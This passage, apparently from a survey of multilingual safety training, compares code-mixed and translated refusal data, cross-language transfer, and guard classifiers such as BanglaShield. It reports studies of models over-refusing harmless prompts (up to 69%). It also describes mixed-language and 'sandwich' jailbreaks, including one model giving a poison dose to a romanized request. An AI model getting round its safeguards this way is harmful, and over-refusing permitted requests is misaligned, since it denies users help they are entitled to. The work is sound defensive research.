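$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a good and a bad answer to the same request, and minimizes

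$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{good}}) - r(y_{\text{bad}})\,]\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only one answer at a time, with a label. Leaving out its weights for good and bad answers, it maximizes σ(β(r(y) − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r(y))) for a bad one, where z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. A harmless prompt with a single good answer can therefore go straight into KTO, while DPO would need someone to supply a bad answer too.

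Lim and colleagues tested the models on another 25,000 prompts made from the same collection of comments. For standard English, they used TOXIGEN, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Training | Toxic answers, Singlish (%) | Refusals, offensive Singlish (%) | Refusals, harmless Singlish (%) | Toxic answers, standard English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
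| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then KTO on offensive prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 4.5 |

The abstract claims a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, a figure that Lemofouet and colleagues repeat. In the table, the best combination (SFT, then KTO) cut toxic answers from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate. Some of the remaining toxicity is probably a measurement error. If the model refused 99.6% of the offensive prompts, at least 8.3 of the 8.7 points must come from answers that one classifier labelled as refusals and another as toxic, perhaps because they repeated the offensive words.

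A model trained with DPO on only offensive prompts refused 69% of harmless ones. Its training data contained no harmless requests, so nothing in the loss penalized refusing them. KTO's false refusals also rose, from 1.0% to 30.6%, when Lim and colleagues withheld the harmless prompts. The harmless examples therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO. A developer who prefers DPO could write pairs for harmless requests in which the helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe MPO, a 2025 method that doesn't need preference pairs in each language and narrows the difference between languages in how strongly the model favours a safe answer.

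Lim and colleagues also tried a modified KTO with a corrected penalty term to make training more stable. After SFT, it gave nearly the same toxicity as ordinary KTO (8.5%) but more false refusals (4.1%), so it improved only stability.

Even the 1% false refusal rate may be an underestimate. Lim and colleagues wrote 21 templates but removed ten from the harmless data, because those templates tended to produce toxic answers even to harmless comments. If the offensive prompts were spread evenly across the templates, nearly half used a template that never appeared with a harmless comment. A model could learn to refuse those templates regardless of the Singlish inside them. If the harmless test prompts left out the same ten templates, the test wouldn't detect this.

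The effect on standard English was mostly good. Toxic answers on TOXIGEN fell from 19.5% to 5.9%, even though none of the training comments came from that dataset. Average scores on a set of general English benchmarks fell by 2.9% after SFT and KTO. But Lim and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless English prompts, and the model with the lowest TOXIGEN toxicity, at 4.5%, also refused 30.6% of harmless Singlish prompts. The study doesn't test Mandarin, Malay, Tamil or synthetic mixes. It also covers only offensive speech, so it offers little evidence on requests for dangerous instructions.

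### The experiment that would answer the question

The methods that Lemofouet and colleagues review include only one case of fine-tuning a chat model on mixed text, the Singlish study. MULBERE trained on several languages but put each request in a single one, and the Cohere Labs project used fine-tuning to weaken safety. A short search turned up no study that trains a chat model to refuse synthetic mixes and then tests it on synthetic mixes, natural mixes and single-language text. Such a study would be a grid, with one fine-tuned model per row and the same tests for all of them:

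| Refusal training data | Synthetic mixes | Natural mixes | Text in one non-English language | Harmless requests in every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Translated | Whether translations prepare a model for mixes | The same, for mixes people write | Same form as training | False refusals in the translated language |
| Synthetic mixes | Same form as training | Transfer to real mixed text | Transfer to the plain language | The "mixed means refuse" shortcut |
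| Natural mixes | Whether natural mixes cover artificial ones | Same form as training | Transfer to the plain language | The same shortcut |

The Singlish study fills two cells of the bottom row, natural mixes and part of the harmless column. Every row should start from the same model and the same underlying requests, with equal numbers of examples and matching harmless requests. The test requests must not appear in the training data, and the synthetic test mixes should come from a different generator or dictionary. Cohere Labs also found that changing the fine-tuning settings could completely change how vulnerable a model looked, so each row needs several training runs with different settings.

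A simple ratio expresses how much of the benefit carries over. Let A(r, c) be the ASR of the model trained on data r and tested on column c. For a model trained on synthetic mixes, the share of the gain that reaches column c is

$$T_c = \frac{A(\text{English}, c) - A(\text{synthetic}, c)}{A(\text{English}, \text{synthetic}) - A(\text{synthetic}, \text{synthetic})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that English-only training leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% in every column, and that training on synthetic mixes lowers it to 8% on synthetic mixes, 32% on natural mixes and 38% on plain Hindi. The drop on natural mixes (8 points) is then a quarter of the drop on synthetic mixes (32 points), and the drop on plain Hindi (2 points) is about 6% of it. This would be a poor result despite the large improvement on synthetic mixes.

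The results for the synthetic-mix row could fall into several patterns:

| ASR, synthetic mixes | ASR, natural mixes | ASR, one non-English language | Refusals of harmless mixes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model learned the style of the augmentation |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | It handles mixing but still needs English words to detect the danger |
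| Falls | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Refusals transfer |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Rises | It refuses mixed text in general |

To interpret the third pattern, a developer also has to look at the translated row. If translations lower the ASR as much as mixed data does in every column, mixing has no benefit over plain translation.

Scoring should use the three labels that Akinode and colleagues used (harmful, refused and off-target). Before any harmful fine-tuning, about 30% of Tiny Aya's replies to harmful mixed prompts were what Cohere Labs calls confused. For instance, some were in the wrong language or treated the prompt as a translation exercise. A safe-or-unsafe score would have rated the model 96% safe, although it refused 66% of the time. Each cell of the grid should list the share of off-target answers next to the ASR.

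An automatic judge can supply these labels only with human checking. In the sample that Banerjee and colleagues had native speakers review, GPT-4o disagreed with them on 17% of the Hindi mixes and 20% of the Bengali ones. The number of test requests matters too. When the ASR is near 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}$$

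or 6 points with 300 requests per cell and 3.5 points with 1,000. Small differences between translated and mixed training would be invisible at the size of most existing benchmarks.

The natural-mix columns should separate romanized text from text in its native script, because Ifebi and colleagues found that mixing and transliteration produce different patterns of vulnerability across languages. The grid should also include at least one language in which a classifier can already detect harm from the model's activations, perhaps Hindi, and one in which it can't, such as Yorùbá.

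## Mixed-language data compared with full translation for safety training

The main alternative to mixing is to translate the harmful requests and their refusals in full. A translated request has normal grammar and is entirely in the target language, including the dangerous word. But every request needs a separate translation for every language. Dictionary mixing avoids this, so its value depends on how expensive the translations are, how many a developer needs, and how far refusals learned in one language spread to others.

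### What translation costs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English requests and wants to cover ten languages. Full translation requires 100,000 translations, and another 100,000 if the answers should also be in those languages. Dictionary mixing requires ten dictionaries and no sentence translations.

The mixtures also give the model much less foreign-language text than full translation does. If the requests average 15 words, the English set has 150,000 words. With the earlier settings (α = 0.8, β = 0.5) and dictionaries that cover 90% of words, one pass through the mixed data contains 54,000 foreign words, or 5,400 per language.

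| Method | Sentence translations | Foreign words per language in one pass | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary mixing, 90% coverage | 0 | 5,400 | English |
| Dictionary mixing, 30% coverage | 0 | 1,800 | English |
| Each request translated into one of the ten languages | 10,000 | about 15,000 | Target language |
| Each request translated into all ten | 100,000 | about 150,000 | Target language |

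The setup in the third row uses as much training text as mixing but gives each language about three times as many words, in whole sentences.

Machine translation is also cheap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of using GPT-4o to write and translate training answers at $650 for supervised fine-tuning examples and $1,200 for preference pairs. (This is a different Qin from the one behind CoSDA-ML.) Having native speakers check the translations costs more, since reading all 100,000 at a minute each takes about 1,670 hours. Checking 1,000 harm-related dictionary entries in each language, at ten seconds each, takes about 28 hours in total.

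Only dictionary methods produce mixed-language data with less work than full translation. Generating the mixtures with a language model takes one call per request and language, the same as translation. Translating first and then mixing in English words takes two calls, though it seems to give the most natural text.

A developer may not need many translations, however. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 preference pairs into each of six languages with Google Translate. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO cut its average ASR on MultiJail from 31.9% to 14.7%. Adding more pairs gave diminishing returns and eventually made the standard methods worse. ASR in Swahili hardly changed (37.8% to 37.1%), so a small translated set doesn't help every language. Translation quality also matters, since the results of the standard methods varied considerably across three translation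 systems of different sizes.

Dictionaries still have an advantage for languages that no system translates well. They can also be used on harmful sentences, which chat models with refusal training often refuse to translate.

### Training in one language and testing in others

A developer would need neither translations nor mixed-language data if refusals learned in English carried over completely to other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this transfer in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because their refusal direction had been removed, then used DPO to teach them to refuse again. Language models wrote the training requests separately in each language instead of translating them. The table shows the ASR averaged over all 12 languages.

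| Training data | Preference pairs | 8B model (%) | 70B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Refusal removed, no retraining | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Eleven languages without English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough and that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest attack success rate for both models. Their averages support this only for the 70B model. After English-only training, that model answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12. For the 8B model, training on all 12 languages gave the worst result of the four. The English-only set was a twelfth the size of the 12-language set,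 so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

The language of the replies may explain why English worked better for the smaller model. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40 percentage points in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model was probably giving the English refusals it had just learned. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question, so it had to refuse in Slovenian without having been trained to do so.

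They also trained the 8B model on one language at a time:

| Training language | ASR in English (%) | ASR in the training language (%) | Average ASR, 12 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| German | 3.9 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 5.0 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Refusals transferred much better from English or French than from Latvian. This resembles Ivanova's finding that the English refusal direction worked in Bashkir but the Bashkir one did little in English. Refusals also transferred well between related languages, as in the dictionary experiments. A model trained only on Spanish had an ASR of 1.9% in Portuguese, and one trained only on Portuguese had 2.1% in Spanish.

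Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, are much less optimistic about transfer from high-resource languages. They tested chat models as released. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 1.5% in English, 12.5% in Chinese, 19.2% in Korean, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. Llama's safety training was mostly in English and evidently didn't transfer well to Bengali or Swahili.

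To explain the gap, they searched for "safety pathways", which are sets of neurons in neighbouring layers that activate together, or affect one another, when the model handles harmful requests. English and the other language share some of these pathways. Replacing the shared pathways' activations with their averages on harmless requests raised Llama's ASR across the non-English languages from 31.4% to 52.7%, while doing the same to an equal number of random pathways gave 31.2%. They then translated harmful requests and safe answers into the other languages and used them to train only the pathways' weights, which make up less than 1% of the model. The table gives average ASR on MultiJail.

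| Model | Before training (%) | All weights trained (%) | Pathway weights trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

Ordinary training on the translated data provided most of the improvement for Llama, while the choice of which weights to update mattered more for Qwen and Gemma. Safety also improved in languages missing from the training data. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and testing on it. The average attack success rate on the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, though Bengali improved less (13.0% to 7.3%) than Korean (10.2% to 1.9%).

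The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The second study found poor transfer from the safety training that developers did before releasing their models. The first study's models had already been through such training, and removing a refusal direction probably leaves most of a model's ability to recognize harm intact, so a few thousand English examples could restore refusals quickly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained 8B model ended up safer in Slovenian (2.1%) than the original chat model (33.7%). The first study's test requests also came from the same generators as its training requests, in the same categories and writing styles, which makes transfer easier. Its 12 languages are all European and use the Latin alphabet, while the second study's worst failures were in Bengali and Swahili.

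One result suggests that refusals learned in European languages can transfer to non-European ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the European data had an attack success rate of 0.0% on MultiJail in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% for the original model. However, a model that refuses nearly everything would score the same, and the main results don't include a test of over-refusal. The European preference pairs contain only harmful requests, and training on pairs of this kind led a Singlish model to refuse 69% of harmless prompts.

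### Translating templates

Neuwinger and colleagues also built MSafeTemp, a large set of safety data that gets around the problem of translators refusing harmful text. It separates the harmful words from the rest of the sentence:

1. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, finds the words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" might become "How do I [harmful action] my neighbour's dog?"
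2. A second model checks that the template makes sense by itself.
3. Gemma translates the template, which is now harmless, and writes two paraphrases in the target language. The second model checks the results.
4. Gemma fills the slots directly in the target language. Harmful words recreate the attack and harmless ones ("wash") give a matching ordinary request. In some versions, the words are local, such as the name of an extremist group in that country.
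5. The second model checks the finished requests.

Templates still have to be translated. The training part of the set starts from 2,500 English requests, which takes 107,500 translations to cover the 43 other languages. But each translated template and its paraphrases can yield up to 15 harmful requests, plus the harmless ones, so each training example requires much less translation. Because the examples all come from the same 2,500 requests, they are less varied than the same number of separately written requests would be.

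For safety training, templates have an advantage over dictionary mixing because they always put the dangerous part in the target language, in a sentence with that language's grammar. Dictionary mixing leaves a dangerous word in English if the dictionary lacks it.

The training mix has about 208,000 harmful requests with refusals, 201,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. It includes 25,000 short harmless requests because the rest of the safety data paired short requests almost only with refusals, which could have taught a model to refuse anything short. The table shows three chat models before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after a further round of DPO. The figures are averages over about 60 languages on requests built from HarmBench, an English benchmark not used in training.

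| Model | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. After training, over-refusal was lower for Apertus, slightly higher for Llama, and seven times higher for Olmo. These rates may be overestimates, because native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. Training also reduced general ability, and Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

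The HarmBench test includes 16 languages that weren't in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues compare trained and held-out languages only on ASR. They report over-refusal for each language, and the last column below is the unweighted average for the 16 held-out languages. Some of those 16 figures may come from very few answers.

| Model | ASR, 43 trained languages (%) | ASR, 16 held-out languages (%) | Over-refusal, 16 held-out languages (%) |
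|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |

The models learned to refuse almost as well in the held-out languages as in the trained ones, and much of Olmo's over-refusal also carried over. But many of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, and Hindi for Urdu. Zulu and Hausa have less of this support, and Apertus still had an ASR of 9.7% in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa after training, compared with an average of 1.4% in the other 14 held-out languages.

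Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. Before this training, the model may have understood too little Amharic to give harmful answers, as with Gemini 3.1 and African languages, and then learned enough to be useful to an attacker. The paper has no comprehension scores to confirm this.

The experiments don't compare template data with plain translations of the same requests, so they can't show how much the slots and fillings added.

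### Training with few or no answers in the target language

Instead of making more translated data, a developer can use the model's own behaviour in English as the target for other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe MPO as needing no preference pairs in each language, but Zhao and colleagues did use 100 translated pairs per language. They start from the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

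$$G = \frac{1}{|y_{\text{safe}}|}\log \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_{\text{unsafe}}|}\log \pi(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)$$

Dividing by the length of each answer stops long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In other words, the typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as likely as that of the unsafe answer in English, and only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language up to the English one:

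$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\, G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{English}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|h_{\text{English}} - h^{\text{ref}}_{\text{English}}\|^2\big]$$

Here G_English comes from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a fixed setting, and the second term keeps the model's activations on English requests close to those of the frozen copy. With the same 700 preference pairs (100 in English and 100 in each target language), MPO lowered Llama's average ASR on MultiJail to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO. The method depends on having one language with reliable refusals. When the target gap came from Bengali, average ASR rose to 58.2%, above the untrained model's 31.9%.

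Qin and colleagues remove the answers altogether with Multilingual Self-Distillation. The same model plays teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at every token:

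$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

In this formula, KL measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, C is the instruction, and y is an answer written by either the student or the teacher. The weight w_t is larger where the teacher is confident and the student gives a low probability to the teacher's choice. This often happens at the words that begin a refusal.

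The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For Llama 3 8B, the average ASR on MultiJail over ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, and in Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Both parts of the teacher's extra information mattered, since the average was 7.0% when the teacher had only the English request and 8.0% when it had only the instruction. The method still needs good translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English.

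Bu and colleagues (2026) take a third approach, training a model to behave consistently across languages. According to Qin and colleagues, this approach needs no answers in lower-resource languages but still depends heavily on English answers.

The ASR figures for MPO and self-distillation mean something different from those in most of the studies above, because both papers count irrelevant or unusable answers as successful attacks. For example, Qwen3 8B still had an ASR of 63.8% in Swahili after self-distillation when the teacher wrote the answers, but 57.1 points of that came from invalid answers and only 6.7 from harmful ones. This definition avoids rewarding a model for failing to understand a prompt, but it also means that ASR can fall simply because the model's Swahili has improved.

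Judges and test settings also make a large difference. The original Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 14.6% on the English part of MultiJail in the MPO study but 1.6% in the MSafeTemp study. Off-target answers should be rare in English, so they probably don't explain this gap. In the MSafeTemp study, a public MPO version of the model averaged 3.9% over the nine other languages, slightly worse than the original's 3.3%. The large gain in the MPO study may therefore depend on how it was measured.

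### Comparisons between mixed and translated safety data

None of these studies compares a model trained on mixed safety data with one trained on translations of the same requests. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used CSRT, the set of synthetic mixed-language attacks that Yoo and colleagues also used, to test models trained on translated pairs. Their test partly covers one condition of the experiment proposed earlier, the effect of translated training on synthetic mixes.

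| Training on translated pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, CSRT (%) | Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail (%) | Gemma 2 9B, CSRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

DPO on translated pairs, with no mixed examples, cut Llama's ASR by 68% on mixed prompts, compared with 54% on single-language prompts. Gemma's ASR on mixed prompts rose slightly after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but one percentage point on CSRT is only about three prompts. Training on translated data can therefore protect a model against artificially mixed prompts, at least when the model responds to the training. The test doesn't cover natural mixed text, and nobody trained a matching model on mixed data for comparison.

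Evidence that mixed-language data protects a model on single-language text as well as translations do comes only from studies whose training data contained no refusals. Mixed data did about as well as translations in Tan and Joty's accuracy tests and better in Rooryck and colleagues' alignment tests. The curriculum of Yoo and colleagues was tested for safety, but its mixed text also contained no refusals.

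Mixtures might still be useful in newer methods such as self-distillation, which doesn't require the student's request to be a full translation. A developer without a good Yorùbá translator could give the student a dictionary mixture and the teacher the English original, and the teacher's refusal would not depend on the quality of the mixture. Qin and colleagues tested only full translations, so it is unknown whether a student trained this way would refuse a request written entirely in Yorùbá.

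A direct comparison could hold either the amount of training text or the preparation work equal. With equal amounts of text, translation has the advantage of more foreign words and correct grammar, so holding the preparation work equal would be a fairer test of mixing. The 28 hours of checking in the example above would cover either 10,000 dictionary entries or about 1,680 translated requests, which is 168 for each of the ten languages. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 pairs per language, so mixing would have to outperform a translated set that is already large enough to make a difference in many languages.

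## Safety classifiers trained on mixed-language text

A developer can block mixed-language requests without retraining the chat model by adding a safety classifier, or guard model, which labels each request safe or unsafe before it reaches the chat model. Some guards also check the answer before the user sees it. If the guard labels a request unsafe, the system declines it, even if the chat model would have answered it. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) notes that guards are also easier to update than the chat model.

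For the same reason, mixed-language data is easier to test on a guard than in refusal training. Each training request needs only a label, so nobody has to write refusals or choose their language. The chat model's weights don't change, so the training can't damage its Korean or its maths. Scoring is also simpler, because a label is right or wrong and nobody has to separate refusals from off-target answers. But data that works for a guard may not teach a chat model to refuse. A guard only has to recognize harm, and Aziz, Hanif and Koto found that chat models can recognize harm and still comply.

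A guard's value also depends on which requests it catches. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested several guards in front of six chat models that, without a guard, complied with 35.8% of harmful requests in Bangla. The guard from *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh et al., 2026), trained on translated data in ten Indian languages, including Bangla, caught about 72% of the harmful requests. If its misses were independent of the chat models' failures, compliance would have fallen to 35.8 × 0.28, or about 10%. It fell only to 16.5%, so the guard tended to miss the requests that the chat models also answered. Either the same requests are hard for both, or some of them aren't very harmful. The guard also blocked 63% of requests that were offensive but deserved an answer.

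### How BanglaShield was made

BanglaShield is a guard trained directly on synthetic mixes. About 250 million people speak Bangla, and they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Kabir and colleagues wanted a guard that handles all of these, and built it in four steps:

1. They took 10,245 prompts from six public Bangla datasets and labelled each one Safe, Offensive (insulting, but not a request for dangerous help), Harmful or Severe.
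2. A translation model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script.
3. Another translation model translated each prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%). An alignment program matched the words of the two versions, and a random 35 to 50% of the matched Bangla words gave way to their translations.
4. They fine-tuned MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages with 237 million parameters, on all three forms of 7,172 prompts. They tested it on 2,049 others, also in three forms, so the model never trained on any version of a test prompt.

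As in *Lost in the Mix*, the new words come from a translation of the whole sentence, so the main risk is alignment errors rather than wrong dictionary senses. In one published example, where a customer asks how to get help from a seller, the program replaced সহায়তা ("help") with the English word "for". In another prompt, which asks how to discourage cancer patients from having treatment, it replaced নিরুৎসাহিত ("discouraged") with उपचार, which is Hindi for "treatment". The mixed version no longer mentions discouraging anyone, but its label is still Harmful. Kabir and colleagues believe their changes preserve meaning, but they didn't check the mixes by hand.

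The table shows macro-F1 over the four labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaShield | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9 | 42.2 | 41.6 |
| Average of six general models | 38.4 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

BanglaShield let through at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, while the general models labelled 47% of unsafe prompts Safe in Bangla script and 63% in romanized form.

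### Why the margin is misleading

The general models were not trained on these labels. Their instructions named the four labels without defining them, so they had no stated boundary between Harmful and Severe. They labeled nearly half of the Severe prompts as Harmful. None of the six is a current flagship model. It is fairer to score only whether they classified prompts correctly as safe or unsafe, and by that measure the general models were right 66 to 76% of the time on Bangla script.

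BanglaShield scores about 99% on that simpler test, but the safe prompts make the test easy. The safety datasets contain few harmless requests, so Kabir and colleagues added negative product reviews. A program sorted each review into one of ten kinds of complaint and inserted it into a fixed template for that kind, such as a question to customer support. These reviews make up 576 of the 698 safe test prompts. A rule that labelled the review templates safe and everything else unsafe would get 1,927 of the 2,049 test prompts right, or 94%, without detecting any harm.

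The remaining 122 safe prompts are a better test of false alarms, and BanglaShield's rate on them follows from its published scores. In Bangla script it passed 0.7% of the 1,351 unsafe prompts, or about 9, and its F1 on the Safe label was 98.1. If it wrongly flagged x safe prompts, then

$$0.981 = \frac{2(698 - x)}{2(698 - x) + x + 9}$$

which gives x ≈ 17. It got every review right, so all 17 errors fall among the other 122 prompts, a false alarm rate of about 14%. The same calculation gives about 14% for mixed text and 19% for romanized text. With so few prompts these rates are rough, but they are far above the 2.4% that comes from counting the reviews.

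Kabir and colleagues assigned the labels on the unsafe side by rule from each dataset's categories and didn't relabel individual prompts. For example, every prompt from the mental health category of XSafety, a multilingual safety benchmark, counts as Harmful. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, found that XSafety and MultiJail include some innocuous prompts, and had GPT-4o relabel both sets for their own tests. A general model that called such a prompt Safe may have been right but would be scored as wrong, while BanglaShield learned the labeling rules from thousands of examples.

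Results by source fit this explanation:

| Source of test prompts | Number | General models, Bangla script (%) | BanglaShield, Bangla script (%) | BanglaShield, mixed (%) | BanglaShield, romanized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 576 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| XSafety | 520 | 18.2 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| LinguaSafe | 682 | 36.4 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 72.8 |
| BanglaSafe | 108 | 9.0 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 86.1 |

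The figures are accuracy on the four labels. BanglaSafe's prompts are based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, and Kabir and colleagues present the jump from 9.0% to 84.3% as evidence that their classifier handles local harms. But 88 of the 108 test prompts are Severe, so a classifier that always answered "Severe" would score 81.5%. LinguaSafe is the most informative row because its prompts already had severity levels and cover all four labels. BanglaShield's 78% there is more than twice the general models' average, and is probably a better guide than 88% to how well the classifier grades new requests.

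### Training on one form at a time

Kabir and colleagues also trained three versions of the classifier, each on a single form. This is close to one row of the grid proposed earlier for chat models, but it uses a classifier and leaves out natural mixes. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test text | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on mixes | Trained on romanized text | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
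| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on mixed prompts carries over to plain Bangla. The classifier trained only on mixed prompts scored 81.2 on Bangla script, six points below the one trained on Bangla script. This transfer is less impressive than it looks, because the program replaced about 40% of the words and left the rest as ordinary Bangla in Bangla word order. Mixes built on English sentences, as in CoSDA-ML, would have given the classifier much less Bangla to train on.

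Mixed training helped most clearly on mixed text, where it raised the score from 76.3 to 85.9. It added almost nothing on plain Bangla, where a classifier trained on all three forms scored 87.8 and one trained on Bangla script alone scored 87.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Kabir and colleagues trained each version only once, and the combined version had three times as many examples, so even the larger gains may come partly from training on several wordings of each prompt.

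The classifier did poorly on Bangla written in Latin letters, whether it was trained on Bangla-script or mixed text. The mixed-only version scored 42.9 on romanized prompts, even though MuRIL's pretraining included transliterated text, which might have linked the two spellings of a word. The chat models also did worse with Latin letters. GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox in a garden when the question was in Bangla script or mixed, but gave an amount when the same question was in Latin letters. Mazumder and colleagues found a similar difference between scripts in Hindi. A developer who can use only one kind of augmentation for Bangla should probably choose romanization over word replacement.

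### Guards trained without mixed text

Three other guards show how much a classifier loses on mixed prompts when nobody has trained it on purpose-made mixes.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 1.47 million translated examples and 430,000 real conversations between users and chat models, some of which may naturally mix languages. The two larger versions have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest has 0.5 billion. Kumar and colleagues credit the real conversations with making PolyGuard more robust, but adding them to the translations changed the two larger versions' average scores by at most 1.5 points and slightly lowered their scores on the team's own benchmark.

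*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a system whose structure is designed to resist mixed-language attacks. A program detects the language of a request, a translation model turns it into English, and a 3-billion-parameter classifier writes an assessment and a label. The system is meant to counter the "sandwich" attack, which places a harmful question between harmless questions in other languages. When the program detects this attack, the translator handles the questions one by one. The translator's training data pairs single-language text in 132 languages with English.

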